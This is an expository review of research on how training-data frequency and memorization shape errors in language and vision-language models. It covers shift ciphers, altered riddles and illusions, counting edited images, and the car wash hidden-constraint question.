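A shift of 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it, and the common formula is the one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers served as a control because ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other, so sorting in descending order is not hard in itself.

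The researchers also checked other possible explanations. Models read tokens rather than letters, which might have made spelling tasks unfair, but GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. The two formulas give different answers to the same question, and one formula's answers might have been more common. The researchers therefore also chose questions for which the answers matched, and GPT-4 scored 44% with one formula and 0% with the other. Their statistical tests generally accounted for the length and probability of both question and answer.

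Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences in rot-13 and 11% of unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The clear exception was giving the birthdays of public figures. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it must have seen that person's birthday in training.

The approach also predicted the content of some wrong answers, as a subtraction bug does. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences, replaced one word in each with an implausible word of similar spelling, and encoded the results in rot-13. When decoding them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one. GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl" in the example above, and "changed" for "chanted" in a sentence about people chanting names.

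When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, its answers had much less to do with the message if the shift was rare. Its rot-13 answers were an average of 3.4 single-letter edits from the correct text, compared with 68.4 for rot-10. In one rot-10 case, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. A model that relies on its prior when it gets almost no information from the message should produce famous text like this.

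Some results fit less well. GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, although 13 is by far the most common in C4. The researchers suggested that GPT-4's training text might contain a different mix of documents from C4. A preference for common words also cannot explain some rot-2 errors. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", although "decryption" is rarer than "decision". It likely chose "decryption" because the instructions had mentioned ciphers. Claude 3 did well on several rare shifts, which suggests a more general decoding procedure, though it still did best on 13.

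Asking GPT-4 about its own difficulties would not have revealed any of this. In September 2023, the researchers collected 15 wrong answers from the chat version on counting, word swapping and rot-10. When they asked it how hard each question had been on a scale from 1 to 10, it answered 1 every time.

### Separating memory, probability and calculation

A model that fails on rot-12 might have memorized rot-13 text without learning to shift letters, or it might shift letters unreliably. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, designed a test to distinguish these two explanations. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. The strings ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and each was exactly two tokens long for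 GPT-4. The prompt included a worked example and told the model to decode one letter at a time.

Each strategy predicts a different relationship between accuracy and the size of the shift. An exact procedure would score 100% everywhere. Memorization would produce high scores only at common shifts. If a model follows a real procedure but can make a mistake at each step, accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises. One can decode a shift of n by going back n places or forward 26 − n, so the number of steps is the smaller of the two. Accuracy should therefore be lowest around 13 and recover towards 25. A model that relies on probability should do better on real words than on nonsense.

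GPT-4's results combined three of these patterns. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts, but it jumped at 13, where a step-by-step procedure should do worst. Shift 13 is a better test of memory than shift 1 because both are common but 13 is more laborious. GPT-4 also did far better on common words. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Some of GPT-4's wrong letters resembled the errors a child makes with a faulty subtraction procedure. Rot-20 turns A into U, and the quick way to decode U is to go forward six places. Going back six places gives O. For shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4's answers clustered on the correct letter and on the letter the same short distance in the wrong direction. A procedure that sometimes mixes up the two directions would produce this second cluster, while memorized text would not.

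The written steps also made it possible to see where the prior came in. If the steps spell out S, T, A, Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model that favors likely words may write STAY. Prabhakar and colleagues compared GPT-4's steps with its final answers on 100 strings of each type:

| Shift and string | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
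|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common word | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 made a mistake in its steps for 74 common words but still gave the right answer for 34 of them. With nonsense, it recovered from only one of 79 faulty attempts. In 14 of the 21 cases where its steps on nonsense were right, it then changed the correct result to a wrong answer. The prior thus helps with words and hurts with nonsense, as in the "owl" calculation. GPT-4 recovered more often with a shift of 13, even on nonsense, perhaps because it had also memorized how to convert coded text directly to plain text.

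Writing out the steps was still necessary. GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy when it wrote out the letters. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level of a prompt without steps, which was zero at most shifts.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic of shifting. The number version removes two obstacles, because it needs no knowledge of the alphabet and its answers are not words. Telling GPT-4 each letter's position in the alphabet raised its accuracy on the letter version, but accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13, so ignorance of the alphabet was only part of the problem.

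### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether training on reasoning would remove these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on it. o1 often beat the older models, but the effect of output probability remained in all four tasks. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

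The effect of task probability on o1 was clear only after the researchers made two of the tasks harder. On the original five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both versions, but many of the scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to show. When every word in a list began with "i", so that the first letter no longer helped, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the answers were less likely.

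OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought but did report its length in tokens, which gave a measure of difficulty besides accuracy. Across the four output-probability tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second task. Rare ciphers also took more tokens than common ones. The other three pairs of tasks showed almost no difference, so the effect had shifted from accuracy to token use in only some cases.

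Tests from 2025 and 2026 use other materials, but several point the same way. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. These are its decoding scores when it was free to write out its reasoning:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
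| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to contamination, meaning that GPT-4o had seen coded words and their solutions in training. That could explain why English was easiest at a shift of 3. It explains the large gaps at 6 and 9 less well, because ready-made solutions should be much rarer at those shifts. A preference for likely words would produce a gap at every shift. Nonsense words did not benefit from the common shift of 3.

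When asked to write a table showing which letter stood for which before answering, GPT-4o wrote the tables correctly but then got only 10% of the English texts right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, counting encoding and decoding together. It could evidently state the rule but not apply it reliably. *CipherBank* (2025) similarly reports that models generally decode structured text better than less structured text, and attributes this to models relying on familiar language more than on the decryption rule.

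Reasoning models again did better on rarer tasks. The Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, is about as simple as a Caesar cipher but less common in training text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did better still, so training on reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

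Better instructions can also narrow the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically generated instructions helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini set to low effort. A model that improves so much with an explanation probably already had some of the underlying ability.

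Together, these tests suggest that the effects shrink as models improve, and that some still appear as extra token use. Newer models have replaced o1, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini. If a current model decodes every message correctly, researchers would need to try harder messages, or a measure such as token use, before concluding that the effect had vanished.

### What the effects are evidence for

People are also sensitive to frequency. They read predictable words faster and do better on a task they have practiced than on a similar new one. They also correct implausible sentences, often reading "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the candle had gone to the daughter. McCoy and colleagues accept this and expect that people would turn "owl" into "own" too. They suspect that people would be less affected overall, because a person who understands shift ciphers can apply one procedure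 to any shift. But they did not give people the same tests, so they say they cannot make strong claims about a difference. Human sensitivity to frequency is therefore a reason to doubt that these errors are distinctive to machines, but not to doubt that training predicts where they occur.

A second objection is that a system that really decodes the message, then uses its knowledge of English to correct mistakes, should also show a probability effect, as a person reading a smudged letter would. The evidence largely supports this account for GPT-4 when it writes out its steps, and Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that its performance reflects both memorization and a noisy form of genuine reasoning. This is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' claim, which is only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models cannot do them. They also note that the tendency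 to favor probable text is useful for correcting typing errors.

The objection does limit what one can infer from a fall in accuracy on unlikely answers, because a model that decodes imperfectly and one that guesses plausible sentences would both be less accurate on them. The distance between the wrong answers and the right ones is more informative. A model that was only guessing would be very unlikely to come as close as GPT-4 did on rot-13, but the Hamlet soliloquy that GPT-4 produced on rot-10 looks like guessing.

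If a model has a prior, researchers should be able to measure it by removing the evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift is a better answer than any other, so any consistent preference must come from the model. For each string, they subtracted the log-probability of a reference shift from that of every possible shift. With many strings, their estimate of the prior comes close to the average of these differences. For example, an average difference of 2 means that the model favors a shift over the reference by about 7.4 to 1.

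All three models preferred some cipher shifts over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favored a single low shift, which may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its preferences more widely. These preferences are a prior over ciphers, not over the decoded sentences, and Cheng and colleagues treat the prior as a summary of behavior rather than something stored in the model. The results do show that a model can have such a preference even with no message to decode.

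The hardest objection is that later stages of training change the objective. The 2024 *Embers* paper set those stages aside on the grounds that next-word prediction takes up most of training. In the o1 paper, McCoy and colleagues reply that a complete analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had. They attribute o1's better scores to its training on reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability to next-word prediction, which it probably also went through. They suggest this sensitivity could enter when the model writes its chain of thought or when it chooses between possible chains.

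This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If success counts as evidence of one kind of training and failure as evidence of another, almost any score will fit. The theory still predicts that o1 will do worse on unlikely answers and need more tokens for them, and either prediction could have turned out false. It does not predict how large these differences should be after a given amount of training on reasoning.

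The results also don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of its answers, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. All five of their main models learned by predicting text. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on the same text with different objectives and compare their errors.

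## What happens when a familiar riddle or illusion no longer has its trick?

Famous riddles appear on many websites, usually with their answers, so a model that solves one may have worked out the trick or may only be repeating the answer. To find out which, researchers keep the look of a familiar item but change the fact that made it tricky, which usually makes the old answer wrong. They have done this with riddles, illusions, pictures of everyday objects and mathematics problems.

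If a model still gives the old answer, it may have recalled that answer without using the changed fact. It may also have missed the change, or noticed it but taken the question to mean something else. A missed change is a more serious possibility with pictures than with text, because a vision-language model may be unable to see a fifth leg on a dog.

### Altered riddles

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a matched pair. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Sunday. The expected answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Another riddle asks how three girls who share one umbrella all stay dry, and the answer is that it isn't raining. In the altered version it is raining, but each girl has her own umbrella.

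The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. They requested one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked each response as right or wrong and as literal or "inventive" (relying on a trick or an unusual reading). Its marks closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 240. The researchers also gave 100 people six questions each, half of them altered, with no time limit.

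| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden this reversal, because it was 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people.

The content of the errors is more informative than their number. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% used an inventive reading. If the models were merely careless, they should also have made many literal mistakes, such as miscounting days or eggs. People's errors on real riddles were more evenly split, and 57.6% were too literal.

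The new wording often made a difference. The models used inventive readings in 82.7% of trials with real riddles but 49.7% of trials with altered ones.

The study doesn't show how models compare with people who know the riddles equally well. The researchers discarded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but the models had probably seen many of the riddles during training. A person who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday".

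### The memorization test

To measure how well each model had memorized the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave it the first 40% of the words of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% because, in a pilot, the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and the first 60% left little to complete except stock endings such as "How is that possible?" They scored each continuation by how much of the real text it reproduced in the right order, and counted scores of at least 0.8 out of 1 as nearly verbatim.

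| Model | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Accuracy on real riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
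| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recalled more riddles also tended to solve more of the real ones, but this could just mean that stronger models are better at both. The researchers therefore compared a model's recall of each riddle with its accuracy on that riddle and on the altered version, while allowing for differences between models and between riddles. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a right answer were 1.43 times as high for the real riddle but only 0.76 times as high for the altered one. If a model would otherwise get a question right half the time, its accuracy would be about 59% on the real riddle and 43% on the altered one.

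These opposite effects are the study's best evidence that the models were recalling answers, because general ability should have raised accuracy on both versions. However, recall does not always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it used an inventive reading in only about 3% of trials with altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude.

### When the trick answer may be reasonable

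Some questions have more than one good answer. The cowboy in the real riddle could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday, slept and left that morning. In the altered version, his horse could still be called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per question, but in their main results they also accepted other valid answers. The models did much worse on altered riddles under either scoring rule.

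A few of the altered riddles are also flawed. One riddle mentions a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The answer is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks for a spelling without any T's, and the answer key lists this as impossible because "that" contains a T. This supposedly literal answer still relies on the original wordplay.

None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. This matters because extra reasoning helped GPT-5 so much with garden-path sentences. The study shows how these models answer quickly, but not how many of the errors they would still make if they reasoned for longer.

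Another objection is that a person who types the cowboy riddle with "Monday" at the end has probably misremembered it. Few people wonder how someone can arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. If most people who send that question want the original riddle's answer, "the horse is called Sunday" is a helpful reply.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a closely related objection, that expecting a trick is rational statistical inference if almost every question that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that their conclusion holds whether one calls this pattern matching or rational inference, because the models still don't check whether a particular question needs a trick.

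Anyone who raises the statistical objection already accepts that the question's appearance decided the answer, so the reply is convincing there. It is less convincing against the idea that the model treats the question as a misremembered riddle, because a model can do that only after detecting that the wording differs from the original. A better test would state in the prompt that the wording is deliberate. If the model still gave the trick answer, the error could not be explained as an attempt to correct a misquotation.

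### False illusions

Ullman used the same design with pictures in December 2024. He took ten illusions and made a lookalike of each without the trick. For a grid like Hermann's, he drew real gray squares at the crossings. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, he drew lines of plainly different lengths. He replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

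Of the eight models Ullman tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini were the best at recognizing the real illusions, but they also described most of the false ones as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they made this mistake on all or nearly all of the false ones. They even reported illusions in some of the simple drawings he had included as easy checks. Ullman scored the answers himself and did not test people, and newer models have since replaced all eight.

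Ullman argues that these errors cast doubt on the models' correct answers too. When a model describes the Müller-Lyer illusion as a person would, it may only be matching the picture to similar ones from its training. He accepts that people who know an illusion might also be fooled at a glance by a picture that only resembles it, but expects them to see their mistake on a closer look.

In such tests, the question "Which circle is bigger?" is ambiguous because it could mean actual or apparent size. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked about each separately in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. The right answers are that the two are the same size and that one appears bigger. GPT-4o answered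 both questions correctly for 75.0% of the real illusions, compared with 62.5% for people.

The researchers then took the illusions on which GPT-4o had answered both questions correctly and showed it the false versions, in which one circle really was bigger. It got both questions right only 14.3% of the time. In 81.0% of cases it was right about how the picture looked but wrong about the actual sizes or other features. Claude 3.5 never got both right, while people always did. These two models, both since superseded, could correctly describe a famous figure's actual features and how it looks, but they kept giving the same two answers after the figure had changed.

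### Counting legs and stripes

Pictures of familiar objects allow a similar test without any illusion. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other images. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On altered images, an average of 17.05% of their answers were correct, and 75.70% were the familiar ones, such as four legs for a five-legged puma.

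Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. This suggests that recognizing the scene helps trigger the usual count, although cropping may also have made some details easier to see. People given limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so poor visibility may explain some of the errors.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made the changes easier to see and kept most of the counts small. It used 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are for the majority answer of 25 people, which is usually more accurate than one person's.

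The models chose from four options, and on the altered images the usual count made up 77% of their errors. Random choice among the three wrong options would have made it about a third. An inability to count would not alone explain this preference.

Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models in the study, scored 96.9% on normal images and 47.5% on altered ones. Models were more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing than when one was added. Replacing words such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone must have been enough to prompt the usual count.

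The researchers also told the models that some images might have been digitally altered and that they should count only what was visible. If a model had been treating a third ear as a drawing error, as it might treat a changed riddle as a misquotation, this instruction should have led it to count the ear. But average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added an average of 3.8 points.

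The bias is stronger for some kinds of pictures than others. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 got 93.2% of counting questions right on original images but only 15.1% on altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers followed the familiar pattern. But on altered industrial images, it got 85.1% right. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), an informal test by Batra, the model counted correctly in all four of his altered drawings, including one of a six-legged cat. The drawings were crude, though, and the cat had "Count carefully!" written under it.

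Some evidence suggests that models detect changes that their answers leave out. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) measured how much ten models' internal activity differed between paired pictures, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. The difference was about as large when a model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly. This is evidence against the idea that the models simply failed to detect the change, but it does not show that they could have used the information.

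### Different causes in different models

A model can fail on an altered illusion because it recalls the original or because it can't see the difference. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tried to separate these causes with a set of tests called VI-Probe. They started with 27 classic illusions and made altered versions in which, for example, two equal circles became unequal. They also made versions of the original and altered pictures without the elements that create the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. For each picture, they asked whether the two things were the same and whether they were different, and gave credit only when both answers were correct.

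They then compared how much accuracy fell with and without the illusion's elements:

R = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |plain original − plain altered|

Each term is an accuracy. The full formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If R is well above 1, the alteration hurts accuracy more when the picture looks like a famous illusion, which suggests recall. If R is well below 1, the researchers suspect weak vision.

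| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Plain original | Plain altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 points on the plain pictures, so R, the ratio of the two drops, is 1.97. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrode what GPT-5 saw, that memory and perception competed in Claude Opus 4.1, and that the small Qwen model was limited mainly by its vision. Averages would have hidden such differences. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% on the illusions, but GPT-5 did far better on the originals than on the altered versions, while Haiku did slightly better on the altered versions. All of these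 models are now outdated.

The ratio R can be misleading on its own, and the four accuracies show more than it does. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GPT-5-Nano have almost the same R, but on the altered plain pictures GPT-5-Nano scored highest of all 15 models and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored lowest. GPT-5-Nano may just have tended to answer "different", which would also explain its poor score on the plain originals.

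A model may misjudge a line even with a straight one beside it for comparison. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, let Gemini Flash models draw on pictures from the same set of tests. In one kind of problem, the model drew a straight line next to a visibly curved one, then often reported that the curved line was straight. Wang and Wang did not report how many times this happened. They suspect that nearly all pictures of illusions in training data show genuine illusions, so models learn that anything resembling an illusion must be one.

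Sun and colleagues also told models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by "direct visual perception". On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 66.0% for altered pictures but fell from 98.3% to 14.0% for the originals. The researchers interpret this as an all-or-nothing switch from memory to visual analysis.

Another possible interpretation is that GPT-5 took the instruction to rely on perception as a request to describe appearances. With that instruction, it still got every plain original right, so it had not started calling everything different. It mainly called equal things different when the elements of an illusion were present, and in those pictures equal things do look different to people.

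### Appearance and physical fact

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested how much the wording of a question affects models' answers about illusions. Watanabe drew new pictures of 25 illusions and asked about each one in eight ways. One question was neutral ("Which line looks longer?"), and another asked for the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"). The rest asked about appearance after giving the model a warning, a false statement, details about the illusion or the true answer. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 460,800 answers, half of them with extended reasoning allowed.

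The models rarely gave the illusory answer when asked for the physical fact. Sonnet did so less than 1% of the time, and Haiku did so 13% of the time without reasoning and 3% with it. They gave it far more often when asked how the picture looked. Even when the question had just stated that the lines were equal, they gave it between 71% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and whether it could reason.

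Those high figures may partly reflect the wording. A question such as "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick one. Watanabe therefore also reversed the elements that create each illusion, so that the other line should look longer. For questions with two sides, he calculated

D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

across both versions. A model that always says "top" gets a D of 0.5, because the top line is the illusory choice in only one version. After being told the truth, Sonnet with reasoning averaged 0.85, while Haiku without reasoning averaged 0.55, close to chance. Sonnet's answers therefore depended on the details of the picture, as well as on a general expectation of illusions. But they did not always match what people usually report. Sonnet's D was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer illusion and about 0.5 for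 the Ponzo illusion.

Some answers did come from recognizing the figure. In a further check, Watanabe removed from each picture the parts that create the illusion. At least 90% of the time, both models still answered that two patterns famous for seeming to move were moving, and that the Kanizsa figure, which normally makes people see a triangle that isn't there, contained a triangle. People don't see these effects in the altered pictures.

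Watanabe notes that he cannot tell whether the models see the illusions much as people do or have learned how people describe them. A model that has read that lines with outward-pointing fins look longer could apply that rule to a new or reversed drawing without any visual distortion. He also tested only one developer's models and no people.

His results do not show that these newer models would pass the earlier tests with altered illusions. He included real 10% differences only in pictures without the illusion's elements, and the models usually detected them. In the pictures with those elements, "the same" was both the correct answer and the well-known answer to the illusion. GPT-5 was also very good at giving that answer, but it kept giving it when the circles were no longer equal.

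## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

Altered riddles mislead models by resembling famous riddles, while the car wash question resembles an everyday request for advice about a short trip. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines the right answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post soon reached the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

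### The test of 53 models

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to the models through a service run by Opper, the company that published the test. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 of the 53 chose "walk", usually on the grounds that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 chose it between one and eight times, and 33 never did. Some of the first-run successes were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar had chosen "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats it made much the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

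Wunderlich concludes that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten runs can't establish this, because a model that answers correctly one time in ten would still fail all ten about 35% of the time. One of the 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also failed all 20 of Jo's trials with no special prompt. But when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This shows that the model had the relevant fact, but because the question is a strong hint, it doesn't show that the model would have used the fact unprompted.

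People make the mistake too. The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 28.5% chose "walk". They may have had different reasons. The question doesn't say where the car is, so someone who imagined it already at the car wash would be right to walk. Others probably chose "walk" just because the distance was short. The survey offered only two buttons, so nobody could explain their choice.

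The question is somewhat ambiguous, but that doesn't explain most of the models' errors. They justified walking by distance and fuel, not by saying the car was already at the car wash. One exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the car was in the driveway and its owner was at home, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials.

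Wunderlich says that GPT-5, which answered correctly in seven of ten runs, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5 gave different answers across runs, while each person answered only once. If asked again, most people might repeat their first answer.

### Why "drive" can be right for the wrong reason

A model may choose "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it generally recommends driving, which happens to be right here. Changing the errand can distinguish these explanations. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that uses the constraint should switch to "walk", while one that generally recommends driving will still choose "drive".

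Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a study around matched pairs like this. In the Active version of a question, the hidden constraint applies. In the Removed version, one fact has changed and it no longer does. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the constraint-respecting action (here, driving) in the Active version, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

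S = p_A − p_R

Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers on the two versions:

½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always chooses "drive" has p_A = p_R = 1. It gets every Active question right, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

On Li and colleagues' pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, giving it a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. GPT-5.4 had a p_A of 0.92 and a p_R of 0.31, giving it a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.81. The models differ by 0.08 on Active questions but by 0.21 in selectivity.

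The amount by which Active accuracy flatters a model follows from the definitions:

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Here p_R is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is present. If the first error is more common, a test with only Active questions gives too high a score. The score is too high by 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.6 and by about 0.11 for GPT-5.4.

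Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse. Driving 50 meters for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash to clean the car defeats the purpose of the trip. A developer might reasonably accept some unnecessary driving to avoid the worse mistake. But a model that favors driving may still be unable to tell the two situations apart, and selectivity measures whether it can.

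### What happens as the distance changes

Li and colleagues also varied the distance, using seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. This let them read off exact probabilities instead of sampling answers. They placed the text "Final:" at the start of the model's reply and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking. The scores cover 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers, for both the car wash and a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

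Suppose the constraint acts as a gate, so that distance stops mattering once the errand requires the car. The car wash scores would then be negative at every distance, and their curve would be flat. Alternatively, the constraint may be just one more consideration that the model adds to the distance:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

In that case the car wash curve has the same shape as the coffee curve, and a negative δ shifts all of it towards driving.

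All seven models fit the second description better. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the average shift was between −2.0 and −10.1. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First tested distance favoring "drive", coffee | First tested distance favoring "drive", car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
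| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The constraint lowers Qwen3-32B's score at 10 meters from 8.4 to 4.9. But a score of 4.9 still means "walk" is about 134 times as probable as "drive", and the model favors walking to the car wash at every tested distance below two kilometers.

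GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" for all six wordings of the car wash question because it had little preference for walking in the first place. Even for coffee 10 meters away, it made "walk" only about 2.5 times as probable as "drive", so a small shift was enough to change the answer. Its average shift, −2.5, was among the smallest, although a test with only the car wash question would suggest that it understood the constraint better than the other models did. Its car wash score also kept falling as the distance grew, which a gate would have prevented.

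GPT-OSS-120B's success did not carry over to Wunderlich's test, where it answered the original question correctly in only one of ten runs. The two tests used different formats, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But if two competing tendencies in the model are almost equally strong, a change in format could easily change its answer.

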